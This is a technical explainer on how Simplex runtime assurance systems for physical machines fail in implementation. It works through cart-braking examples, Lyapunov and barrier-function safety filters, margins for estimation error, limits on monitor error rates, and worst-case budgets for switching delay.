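# How Simplex runtime assurance systems fail in implementation, and how to prevent it

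## How a Simplex system works and what its guarantee assumes

A Simplex system is a control system with two controllers for one machine. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, verified one takes over when the machine gets close to a state from which recovery is impossible. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a controller's commands while it is running instead of proving beforehand that every command will be safe.

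*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to make software upgrades less risky. Factories and defence systems were still running outdated software because one bug in a new version could stop the whole operation. With a trusted controller ready to take over, engineers could try the new version on the live process. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the controller and planted bugs in it, and none of the bugs degraded the control.

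Today the unverified part is often a learned component. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use a controller trained by reinforcement learning to control a parcel-delivery robot, with a conventional path-following algorithm as the backup. The unverified part can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled it out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

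### The parts and one control cycle

The plant is the machine being controlled. The primary controller is unverified, and is also called the complex, advanced or high-performance controller. The backup controller is verified, and is also called the safety, baseline or high-assurance controller. A monitor, or decision module, selects which controller's command to use, and a switch passes that command to the actuators, which are the motors, brakes or valves that move the plant.

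Each control cycle begins when the sensors take a sample and software turns it into an estimate of the plant's state (for a vehicle, its position and speed). The primary and backup controllers each compute a command from that estimate. The monitor predicts the state the plant would be in one cycle later if the actuators carried out the primary's command. If the predicted state passes a test, the switch sends the primary's command to the actuators. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

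A command of unknown correctness is safe to execute as long as the resulting state stays within the stability margin (Sha, 2008, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*). The monitor therefore doesn't need to check whether the primary's command is a good one, and engineers can replace or retrain the primary without redoing the proof.

On a single processor, the order of these computations matters. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) runs the backup first and puts its command in the actuator buffer immediately. The primary runs next. The monitor runs last and can overwrite the buffer with the primary's command if that command passes. If the primary or the monitor hangs, the safe command is already in the buffer. If a design instead puts the primary's command in the buffer first and relies on the monitor to remove it,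 a monitor that hangs leaves an unchecked command in place.

A Simplex system also needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. Switching rapidly between two controllers can destabilise a plant that either would keep stable on its own, so Jäger and colleagues keep the backup active for a minimum period, called the dwell time, before switching back.

### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

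The monitor's test depends on three sets of states, each containing the next. The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the plant in the safe set from then on. The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor keeps the primary in charge, and the monitor switches to the backup when the plant leaves this set.

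Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its primary controller can accelerate it at up to 3 m/s², and its backup brakes at 5 m/s². The safe set is every state in which the cart has not reached the wall. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/(2a), here 100/10 = 10 m. With perfect knowledge of the state and an instant switch, the cart is recoverable at 10 m from the wall but not at 9.9 m.

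A monitor that tripped at the edge of the safe set would therefore apply the brakes at the moment of impact. If braking starts at 9 m instead of the required 10 m, the cart still hits the wall at √(100 − 2·5·9), or about 3.2 m/s, almost a third of its original speed. The required distance also depends on speed, and a cart at 20 m/s needs 40 m, so the monitor has to check that the distance is at least v²/10, where v is the current speed, instead of using a fixed distance threshold.

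The recoverable set depends on the particular backup as well as the plant. If the same cart could brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 12.5 m to stop. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a car and a wall, but they call the safe set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set", which can confuse readers comparing papers.

In a real system, the trigger set has to be smaller than the recoverable set because the monitor checks the state only once per cycle, and the primary can accelerate between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common method of shrinking the recoverable set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step. Measurement error and switching delay require further margins. The idealised cart needs none of these margins, so its trigger set and recoverable set are the same, with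 the boundary at 10 m.

Each margin reduces availability, the share of time that the primary controller is in control. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a monitor can reject every command. Too much caution can even lead operators to disable the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false fly-up, a pull-up with no ground collision imminent.

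### Deriving the recoverable set from a matrix

The cart's recoverable set can be calculated with school physics. For plants with more variables, the classic method uses linear algebra. Engineers approximate the plant near its operating point by dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x lists how far each state variable is from its target and u is the command. The backup is a linear feedback law, u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix of gains, so the plant under the backup follows dx/dt = (A + BK)x.

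The next step is to find a symmetric matrix P for which the function x'Px (x' is x written as a row) is positive everywhere except at the target and decreases along every path the plant takes under the backup. For this, P must be positive definite and (A + BK)'P + P(A + BK) must be negative definite. A function with these properties is called a Lyapunov function.

The states with x'Px below 1 form an ellipsoid around the target. While the backup is running, a plant that starts inside stays inside, because x'Px cannot rise. If the whole ellipsoid also lies within the safety limits, every state in it is recoverable. A limit of the form a'x ≤ 1 holds throughout the ellipsoid exactly when a'P⁻¹a ≤ 1, and for a single actuator the command stays within its maximum u_max when KP⁻¹K' ≤ u_max². Engineers put these conditions into one convex optimisation problem built from linear matrix inequalities,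 and the solver returns K and P together. At run time the monitor only computes x'Px and compares it with 1.

Hobbs and colleagues work through a small example in which position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, and the backup applies the acceleration u = −x₁ − x₂. Their Lyapunov function is 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². Its rate of change is −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target, and the ellipse where the function equals 1 fits inside the box. However, the command can exceed the actuator's range of ±1, although the tutorial says it stays within that range everywhere in the box. The command is −2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and its magnitude reaches about 1.27 on the ellipse. A separate argument that accounts for saturation can still show that this ellipse is safe, but the Lyapunov calculation alone covers only states where the function is below about 0.62.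 An auditor should check that the optimisation included the actuator limits, since a Lyapunov function computed without them can certify states from which the actuator is too weak to recover.

Researchers still use this construction. In *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*, Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025) solve for the ellipsoid and the feedback law in one such optimisation that includes bounded disturbances, though they blend the two controllers' commands smoothly instead of switching between them as Simplex does. An ellipsoid may not match the shape of the recoverable region. The cart's true boundary is a parabola, so any ellipse that fits inside it leaves out some recoverable states, and the monitor switches earlier than it needs to.

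One way around this is to simulate the backup forward at run time and check that the plant ends up in a small set already known to be safe. Auto GCAS does something similar when it projects its recovery manoeuvre against a map of the terrain. Such checks depend on an accurate model and on finishing the computation within the cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does most of the analysis at design time, and the monitor then assembles the recoverable set that fits the current situation. The monitor took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period. A safety argument has to use the worst case, which here is nearly 150 times the average.

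### The safety proof and the five things it takes for granted

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues give a compact version of the proof, by induction over the monitor's samples. Suppose the plant is in a recoverable state when the monitor takes a sample. The monitor computes every state the plant could reach before the next sample under the primary's current command. If none of these states breaks a safety limit, and every state possible at the next sample is recoverable, the primary stays in charge. The plant then remains safe until the next sample, when it is again in a recoverable state. If either check fails, the backup takes over at once. Because the plant is still in a recoverable state, the backup can keep it safe from then on, by the definition of "recoverable". Since the plant starts in a recoverable state, it never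 leaves the safe set.

The argument assumes nothing about the primary except its current command, so it holds for any primary, however bad. It does make several assumptions about the equipment. The proof refers to the plant's actual state, but the monitor tests a sensor reading. "At once" has to mean within a definite time on real hardware. For the backup to keep the plant safe, its program must still be running and its brakes must still have pressure. The monitor must be running the code and constants that the engineers verified. The prediction "under the primary's current command" also requires the actuators to receive the command that the monitor checked, and no other.

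Yang and colleagues explicitly assume reliable hardware, because "Simplex is not intended to tolerate hardware failures". The 1995 report, by contrast, included a version with three computers that monitor one another and vote, which could survive a failure or malicious interference confined to one of them. Much of the later literature analyses a single pair of controllers and often assumes that the design is correct too. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, object that the original papers and many recent ones assume a verified backup and correct switching logic. They call these assumptions very strong.

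Their method supplies the missing proofs for the design. But even a correct design leaves all five implementation assumptions unproved, because they are facts about sensors, processors, memory or wiring, which calculating K and P cannot establish. Sha lists three properties to verify separately: that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault in the fault model. That list omits a true state and exclusive control of the actuators. All five assumptions follow, each with a typical way it can fail.

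1. The monitor reads the true state. A range sensor that reads 2 m too long leaves the cart's primary in charge until the wall is 8 m away, and the cart then hits it at about 4.5 m/s or faster. (Abdi and colleagues write this assumption down explicitly: faults do not alter sensor readings.)
2. The switch happens in time. An overloaded processor delivers the braking command late, and the cart spends the delay closing on the wall at 10 m/s or more.
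3. The backup still works when its turn comes. A crash in an operating system that both controllers run on stops the backup along with the primary, an exposure that led Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, to design hardware and software together, with dedicated hardware as one remedy.
4. The monitor is intact. A stray memory write from the primary can change the monitor's threshold, and so can an intruder with administrator rights, at which point, Abdi Taghi Abad (2019) warns in *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, "all bets are off" for the physical plant.
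5. The actuators act only on the switch's output. A maintenance tool or a compromised network device with its own path to the motor driver sends a throttle command after the switch has already selected the brake. Sha and colleagues required the primary's software to communicate with the outside only through the safety unit, perhaps including device input and output, because otherwise the safety unit could not lock it out.

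## Setting the switching threshold when the monitor sees only an estimate

A monitor reads the state from an estimator, a program that combines sensor readings with a model of the plant. The estimate differs from the true state, so the monitor has to switch early enough to allow for the error. The cart's 10 m boundary assumed perfect knowledge of the state, so on real hardware the monitor has to switch before the cart reaches it.

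### How an estimator works and how it goes wrong

An estimator alternates between predicting and correcting. Suppose the cart's estimator puts it 13.0 m from the wall at 10 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts 12.0 m, but the range sensor reads 12.4 m. Engineers call the 0.4 m difference the residual, or innovation. The estimator adds a fraction of it, say a quarter, to the prediction to get 12.1 m. It corrects the speed in the same way even if no sensor measures speed, because a cart that is repeatedly farther from the wall than predicted must be moving more slowly than predicted. A Kalman filter, the most common kind of estimator, recalculates the fraction at every step from the noise levels that its designers specified for the sensor and the model.

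Random noise makes the estimate jitter around the true value. A smaller correction reduces the jitter, but the estimate then lags when the plant changes course. Bias is harder to deal with because the residual doesn't reveal it. If a sensor always overstates the distance by 2 m, the estimate becomes 2 m too long as well, and the residual shrinks to zero as it would with an accurate sensor. If a sensor freezes and keeps reporting 15 m while the cart moves, the estimated distance stays at 15 m and the estimated speed falls towards zero, because an unchanging distance implies a stationary cart. The calculated stopping distance, v²/10, therefore falls too.

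During a sensor dropout, the estimator runs on prediction alone, so a speed error of 0.4 m/s adds 0.4 m of position error every second. The estimate can also diverge while the sensors are working properly. If the designers specified too little model noise, a Kalman filter gives new readings less and less weight, and its computed uncertainty shrinks while its actual error grows. A monitor that bases its margin on that computed uncertainty will narrow the margin when it should widen it.

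### Missed switches and false switches

These errors can cause a missed switch or a false switch. In a missed switch, the plant is no longer recoverable but the estimate still passes the monitor's test. In a false switch, the estimate fails the test while the plant is in no danger. A false switch that makes a cart brake unnecessarily mainly reduces availability, but on other machines a false switch can have far more serious consequences.

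On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began to send occasional, wildly wrong values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large, so the flight control computers automatically push the nose down near the limit, overriding the pilot. They did so twice within three minutes, although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) lists injuries to at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew.

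Two of the three units were correct throughout, and the computers had a defence against bad data. They compared the values from the three units, and when one stood out, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds before going back to live data. The Bureau found that this worked for almost every pattern of spikes, but that a second spike arriving 1.2 seconds after the first was not filtered out. It knew of no other such accident in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

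Flight 72's protection, though not a Simplex switch, could also take control away based on an estimate. Widening a margin to prevent missed switches causes more false switches, so whoever sets the threshold needs to know what the backup does to a healthy machine when it takes over unnecessarily.

### Requiring every possible state to be recoverable

The basic fix is to switch unless every state consistent with the estimate is recoverable. Suppose the cart's estimated distance is accurate to within 0.5 m and its estimated speed to within 0.4 m/s. At an estimated 10 m/s, the true speed may be 10.4 m/s, and the cart would then need 10.4²/10, or about 10.8 m, to stop. The wall may also be 0.5 m closer than estimated, so the monitor has to switch at an estimated 11.3 m. At any estimated distance d and speed v, it leaves the primary in control only while d − 0.5 ≥ (v + 0.4)²/10.

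The extra margin is 1.3 m at 10 m/s but 2.1 m at 20 m/s, because a given speed error adds more stopping distance at higher speeds. An auditor who finds a single fixed margin in the code should ask what speed it was calculated for. The distance left between the stopped cart and the wall also varies from run to run, from zero when both errors are at their worst to 2.6 m when both are in the cart's favour.

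The same rule gives a formula for an ellipsoidal recoverable set, where the monitor tests whether x'Px is below some level c. If the estimation error is at most ē in length and the estimate passes the test with c lowered to (√c − ē√λ_max(P))², then every possible true state passes the original test. Here λ_max(P) is the largest eigenvalue of P. In the two-variable example from the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the actuator limits restricted c to 0.62. An estimation error of up to 0.1 lowers the level to about 0.46, which removes roughly a quarter of the ellipse's area.

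### When the backup runs on the same estimate

The cart's backup is full braking, which needs no estimate once it has begun, so an estimation error can delay the switch but cannot weaken the recovery. Most backups, however, are feedback laws that compute their command from the estimate, u = K(x − e), where e is the estimation error. The plant then follows dx/dt = (A + BK)x − BKe. The error disturbs the plant for as long as the backup runs, and higher gains amplify the disturbance.

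A recoverable ellipsoid calculated for perfect feedback may not contain the plant once there is estimation error. The matrix Q = −[(A + BK)'P + P(A + BK)] measures how fast the Lyapunov function falls under perfect feedback. The plant still stays inside the ellipsoid x'Px ≤ 1 if λ_min(Q) ≥ 2ē‖PBK‖√λ_max(P). *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition, but with the smallest eigenvalue of P where the argument needs the largest. Estimation error does the most harm where the boundary is closest to the target, and the printed condition checks the distance at which the boundary is farthest away. The paper's numerical example also passes the corrected test, with a right-hand side 0.59 times the left, but a long, thin ellipsoid can pass the printed test and still let the plant out.

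Simulating the backup forward is also difficult, because its commands will depend on future estimates, which depend on sensor readings that do not exist yet. The method that van Wijk and colleagues propose avoids this problem by using an envelope in a filter built on a barrier function. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter passes on the command closest to the primary's that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the limit on how fast h can fall shrinks to zero as h does. The filter adjusts the primary's command, whereas a Simplex switch replaces it, but the same margins apply to both.

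The method starts from an error-bounded estimator, whose error never exceeds a known function δ(t). The filter simulates the backup controller from the current estimate over a fixed horizon, without sensor corrections. It then surrounds the predicted path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true path. The whole envelope must stay in the safe set, and its far end must lie in a small backup set, where the backup controller can keep the plant indefinitely despite the estimation error.

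For a linear plant, the envelope's radius τ seconds ahead is δ(t)‖e^{Aτ}‖. The cart takes two seconds to brake from 10 m/s, so a speed error of 0.4 m/s adds 0.8 m to the initial position error of 0.5 m. The total is 1.3 m, the same margin as before. The general formula for nonlinear plants is much more conservative, because the radius grows exponentially with the prediction horizon. If the growth rate is 1 per second, a three-second prediction multiplies the initial error by about 20. The paper gives a tighter bound for backup controllers that make neighbouring paths converge.

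Unlike earlier methods, this one handles actuator limits. A filter can reach a state where no command within the actuator's range satisfies its constraint. In this method, the backup's own command is always within range and always leads to safety, so the filter can fall back on it, much as a Simplex system would. The simpler version of the proof covers a backup that executes the commands computed along the predicted path, whereas the paper's fallback rule feeds the backup live estimates. A backup that keeps using live estimates needs the second version of the proof, whose envelope allows for the corrections.

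The evidence so far comes from two simulations. In one, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation rate below 0.1 rad/s with an initial estimation error of up to 0.02 rad/s. A standard backup filter that treated the estimate as exact let the true rate exceed the limit, while the new filter kept it below the limit. Neither simulation includes any error in the model of the plant, so wind, wear or an unexpected load would need a separate margin.

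### What other filters guarantee, and their price

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues accounted for measurement error by evaluating the barrier condition at the estimate and subtracting a penalty proportional to the error bound. They tested this on a Segway that had to stay within 2 m of its starting point and located itself with a camera whose error they bounded at 0.4 m. When driven forward at 1 m/s under a standard filter, the Segway crossed the 2 m limit after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position was still inside. With the penalty, both the true and the estimated position stayed inside.

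This guarantee covers the original safe set, provided the error bound is right and the filter can find a command. The size of the penalty depends on how steeply certain functions vary, and Cosner and colleagues estimated some of these slopes by taking the largest value sampled in simulation, which can miss a steeper spot. As the error bound grows, the penalty can also rule out every command. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give a one-variable example in which the estimate is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The 2021 condition has no solution there, although the command u = 2 satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the range.

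In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) give a method that needs no error bound at the design stage. They reason that a wrong estimate does harm by producing a wrong command. L_g h measures how strongly the command affects h, so a command error of at most d can lower dh/dt by at most ‖L_g h‖d. They therefore require the barrier condition to hold with a margin of γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖². With command errors up to γ₁, the plant stays in the original safe set. Larger errors expand the region it may enter, and γ₂ controls how quickly that region grows with the error.

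That second guarantee allows a slightly enlarged safe set, which is tolerable if the limit is a lane marking with a hard shoulder behind it, but not if it is a wall. Engineers still need an error bound to work out which of the two guarantees they have. Simply raising the parameters doesn't help. In one simulation with both set to 2 and little actual error, a robot stayed near the middle of its corridor instead of following its route. Very high values even reduce the error that the filter can tolerate, because small changes in the estimate then cause large swings in the command.

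The 2026 method by Tan and colleagues applies the repair from the cart example directly by requiring the command to satisfy the barrier condition at every state the system could be in. This gives infinitely many constraints, but each is a linear inequality in the command u, so the filter can enclose all their coefficients in a polygon or ellipsoid and solve a small optimisation problem instead. In a two-variable simulation, the filter kept the system safe at every error level tested and interfered less than the older filters, while the 2021 method ran out of feasible commands above an error of 0.1. Tan's method does not yet guarantee that a feasible command now will leave a feasible one at the next step. The backup in van Wijk and colleagues' method is meant to provide that guarantee.

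Requiring one command that suits every possible state can leave a robot dithering in front of an obstacle. If the robot may be slightly left or slightly right of the centre line, no single steering command is right for both positions. As a compromise, the filter in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) takes the worst case over all possible states for the plant's uncontrolled motion, but evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimate. A quick check afterwards can certify that the chosen command is safe for every possible state. Rober, Jia and How then trained a neural network to imitate this filter and tuned it to intervene less, but the network has no formal guarantee.

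They flew a simulated quadcopter past an obstacle 1,000 times with each filter. With the error parameter at 0.3, the results were as follows.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, both parameters 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, both parameters 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
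| Tan and colleagues | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Rober and colleagues, certifiable version | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Rober and colleagues, learned version | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that covers every state takes 45 ms, which is too slow for a controller that runs every 20 ms. The learned filter is the fastest of the three that had no unsafe runs. Without a proof, however, the only evidence of its safety comes from trials, and 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. On a real robot dog, the learned filter avoided two obstacles in all ten trials, while a standard filter did so in seven out of ten. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the standard one about one time in ten. The recorded paths are stronger evidence than the count because they show the standard filter steering by a position that was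 plainly wrong.

If a safety argument depends on the Simplex monitor, the learned filter belongs with the primary controller, where its mistakes don't affect that argument. The methods with proofs are candidates for the monitor.

### A limit that no threshold can beat

Better filters reduce the errors that uncertainty causes, but some of these errors are unavoidable. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a lower bound on the error rates of any monitor. The bound concerns a command that is safe in state x but unsafe in state x′. The monitor wrongly admits the command in x′ with probability α and wrongly refuses it in x with probability β. How well the sensors distinguish the two states is measured by δ, the total variation distance between their distributions of readings, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and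 1 if they never overlap. The bound is α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The monitor admits the command in x′ with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on the readings, so moving from x′ to x can raise that probability by at most δ. The monitor therefore admits the command in x with probability at most α + δ. This probability is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

Suppose the cart can safely coast for one more cycle at 11.2 m from the wall but not at 10.8 m, and that the range sensor has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. One reading gives δ ≈ 0.38, so by the bound, a monitor that admits the command at 10.8 m at most once in a thousand times must refuse it at 11.2 m at least 62 per cent of the time. Sixteen independent readings raise δ to 0.95 and lower that minimum to under 5 per cent. But if the sensor may have an unknown constant bias of 0.4 m, the two distances can produce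 identical readings however many the monitor collects. Then δ is 0, and the monitor has to refuse the safe command 99.9 per cent of the time unless it also has a different kind of sensor.

A partially observed machine can still be run safely. The design analysis may show that the plant can never reach the ambiguous unsafe state. Otherwise, the monitor can restrict the primary to commands that are safe in every state it cannot rule out, and hand over to the backup when no such command exists. Wan and colleagues show that if the monitor applies this rule by a fixed calculation, the probability of ever breaking a safety limit is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state leaves the assumed set at any time during the run and η is the risk that remains in the design-time proof. The classic Simplex guarantee is the special case in which the assumed set is a single point and Γ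 is zero.

Γ is easy to underestimate. If thirteen state variables each have an independent 95 per cent interval, all of them lie inside their intervals only 51 per cent of the time. The paper also warns against applying a statistical test to each proposed command separately. If the primary resubmits after a refusal, as learned planners often do, a 5 per cent chance of admitting each bad command becomes a 40 per cent chance of admitting at least one in ten independent tries.

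### Monitors that carry a set of possible states

To check all possible states, the monitor needs a compact way to store them. A box, with one interval per variable, is simple but does not record how errors are related. If the cart is faster than estimated, then a second from now it will also be closer to the wall than estimated, but a box still includes states where it is both faster and farther away. A zonotope preserves the relationship between errors. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_k, called generators, and contains every point c + d₁g₁ + … + d_k g_k with each dᵢ between −1 and 1. The cart's speed error starts as the generator (0, 0.4) in distance and speed. After one second it becomes (−0.4, 0.4), so an extra 0.4 m/s of speed comes with 0.4 m less distance to the wall.

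Every new measurement adds generators to the zonotope, so the monitor has to replace it regularly with a simpler one that contains it. This can never cause a missed violation as long as the measurement errors stay within their bounds, but the extra volume causes false alarms. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) compared four standard ways of simplifying on a simulated robot arm that had to keep out of a forbidden region. The best single method raised false alarms in about 30 per cent of the harmless cases. Choosing among the four at each step cut this to about 2 per cent, and a small neural network could make the choice fast enough for a Raspberry Pi 5. Because the network can only pick among sound methods, a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but does not compromise safety. A learned component is therefore much safer here than in the filter itself.

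Two per cent is still a high false-alarm rate for a Simplex switch. At the arm's ten checks a second, it would mean an average of one false alarm every five seconds, though the alarms probably cluster near the forbidden region. Krsmanović and colleagues also count only the false alarms that simplification adds, because they compare each verdict with that of an unsimplified zonotope. The figure therefore excludes false alarms caused by the sensors' own uncertainty.

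### When the error bound is wrong

Almost everything above depends on an error bound, which is usually the least certain number in the design. The Segway's 0.4 m bound came from comparing its camera with a motion-capture system, and a dirty lens or a featureless wall could produce an error that did not appear in any trial. No margin in metres covers an obstacle that the perception software fails to detect at all, so handling that case requires a detector separate from the primary's.

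The methods differ in how they behave when the estimation error exceeds its assumed bound. The 2021 measurement-robust condition gives no guarantee in that case. In a one-variable simulation that started slightly outside the safe set, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that a large enough error let the state grow without limit under the 2021 filter, while their own filter kept it within a wider but finite region. The Γ of Wan and colleagues can account for the risk that the bound is wrong, but someone still has to supply a value for that risk.

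The estimator's residuals give some warning that its error figures are wrong. Van Wijk and colleagues show, as a step in a proof, that when a sensor reads a variable directly, the residual cannot exceed the estimation error bound plus the largest sensor noise. This limit makes a good check, though they do not use it as one. If the cart's distance error is at most 0.5 m and the sensor noise at most 0.1 m, a residual of 0.9 m means at least one of those bounds is wrong. For a Kalman filter, engineers usually divide the squared residual by the variance the filter predicts for it. With one sensor, this ratio should average about 1. An average of 4 means the residuals are twice as large as the filter predicts, which is typical of divergence.

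The residual can disprove the error bound but cannot confirm it. If the cart's range sensor freezes while the cart is moving at 10 m/s, the next reading is 1 m off and trips a 0.6 m alarm. Within a few readings the estimate has followed the frozen value and the residual is small again, so the alarm has to latch. A bias that grows by 1 cm per reading never trips the alarm, because the estimate follows it, and after 200 readings the distance is 2 m off. The robot dog in the trials by Rober and colleagues underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and without an external position fix it could not check its odometry. The learned filter tolerated the drift because the experimenters had measured it beforehand and set the error bound to cover it.

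Slow errors of this kind show up only in comparison with a sensor that works on a different principle, for instance when wheel rotations disagree with the change in measured range. The error bound in the switching rule should therefore be the largest error that can get past all the checks, including the error that builds up before an alarm goes off. This is often much larger than the largest error seen in testing. An attacker who falsifies readings can also keep the residuals small, so attacks need other countermeasures.

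The designer also has to decide what an alarm should do. For the cart, it should switch to the backup, because full braking works without an estimate. But a backup that needs the estimate to keep an aircraft or a pendulum upright would be affected by the same fault that set off the alarm. Such a machine needs either a second estimator that leaves out the suspect sensor or a cruder backup that needs only the remaining sensors. The designer has to recalculate the recoverable set for whichever option is used.

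## Budgeting the delay before the backup takes control

A monitor with a perfect estimate of the state can still switch too late, because switching takes time. The reaction delay runs from when the plant leaves the trigger set until the backup's command acts on the plant, and the primary still controls the plant during that time. At 10 m/s, the cart covers 2 m during a 0.2 s delay, and more if the primary is accelerating it.

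### Where the time goes

Suppose the cart's range sensor takes a reading every 40 ms and its monitor runs every 50 ms. The numbers in this budget are invented, but budgets for real systems have much the same rows.

| Part of the delay | Typical (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sensor reading and sending it | 25 | 50 |
| Estimator lag | 15 | 20 |
| Waiting for the next decision cycle | 25 | 50 |
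| Monitor's computation | 1 | 10 |
| Switch | 1 | 5 |
| Backup's first command | 3 | 15 |
| Brakes building up force | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 200 |

The waiting times arise because the cart can cross the boundary just after the sensor takes a reading, and the next reading can arrive just after the monitor starts a cycle. Running the sensor, estimator and monitor in sequence from one clock removes most of the second wait. If the estimation error bound already covers the estimator's lag, the designer shouldn't count it again here. The last row assumes no braking until the brakes reach full force, which is pessimistic but safe.

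The design has to use the right-hand column. A designer who used the typical 110 ms would put the trigger at 11.8 m from the wall. If the delay then reached 200 ms while the primary was accelerating, the cart would hit the wall at 3.9 m/s. Long delays may also come at the worst moments, since a cluttered scene gives the software more to compute. Adding up the worst cases is pessimistic because they rarely coincide, but a designer who uses a smaller total has to show that they can't coincide, not just that they haven't in the logs so far.

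Several things can push a delay past its budget:

- **Jitter** is variation in when a task starts or finishes. If one 50 ms cycle starts 5 ms early and the next 5 ms late, 60 ms pass between checks.
- **A missed deadline** can add a whole cycle.
- **Stale data** can make a punctual check useless. In one of their simulations, Jäger and colleagues gave the robot a satellite position fix once a second, so a fix could be 20 control cycles old. The software should timestamp readings at the sensor, because a timestamp added on arrival hides the transport delay.
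- **Contention for shared memory** can slow a monitor that has a processor core to itself. Cores usually share a memory bus and often a cache, so a neural network loading its weights on one core can hold up the monitor on another. Partitioning the memory can bound this effect, but a timing test with the primary idle won't reveal it.

### The condition for a safe delay

Let T be the longest possible reaction delay. The monitor may leave the primary in charge only if, for every command the primary could issue, the plant stays in the safe set for the next T seconds and is in the recoverable set at the end of them. Yang and colleagues assumed in their proof that the primary's current command stayed in force until the next sample. If the delay spans several cycles, the primary has time to change its command, so the check has to cover every command it could issue during the delay.

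The backup may also take over sooner than T. The condition covers this if the primary could have issued the same commands as the backup, because an early takeover is then one of the paths already checked. If the backup has its own actuator, such as a separate emergency brake, every state the system can pass through during the delay must also be recoverable.

For the cart, the worst command is full acceleration. With speed v, acceleration a, braking b and delay T, the trigger distance from the wall must be at least vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b). At 10 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s, the cart covers 2.06 m and reaches 10.6 m/s before the brakes act. It then needs 11.24 m to stop, so the trigger distance rises from 10 m to about 13.3 m. A designer who assumed constant speed would set it at 12 m, and an accelerating cart would hit the wall at 3.6 m/s. At 20 m/s, the trigger distance rises from 40 m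 to 46.5 m.

Estimation error increases the trigger distance further. With the earlier error bounds of 0.4 m/s and 0.5 m, the trigger distance is 0.5 + 2.14 + 12.1, or about 14.7 m. Adding the two margins separately (1.3 m for estimation and 3.3 m for delay) gives only 14.6 m. The sum is too small because underestimating the speed also adds to the distance traveled during the delay, and the speed gained during the delay increases the braking distance that the error adds. The gap is 13 cm here, but with a delay of 1 s and a speed error of 2 m/s it would be 3.2 m.

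In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, the monitor runs every Δ seconds and switches to the backup if any command could take the plant out of the recoverable set within 2Δ. (The paper calls this set "safe", but requires that the backup can keep the plant in it forever.) One Δ covers the time until the next check, and the other gives the backup time to run. The framework applies the same rule to a drone's battery, landing the drone if 2Δ of flying at the highest possible drain could leave too little charge to land from its maximum height. Because a battery drains slowly, the battery monitor can use a longer Δ than the collision monitor.

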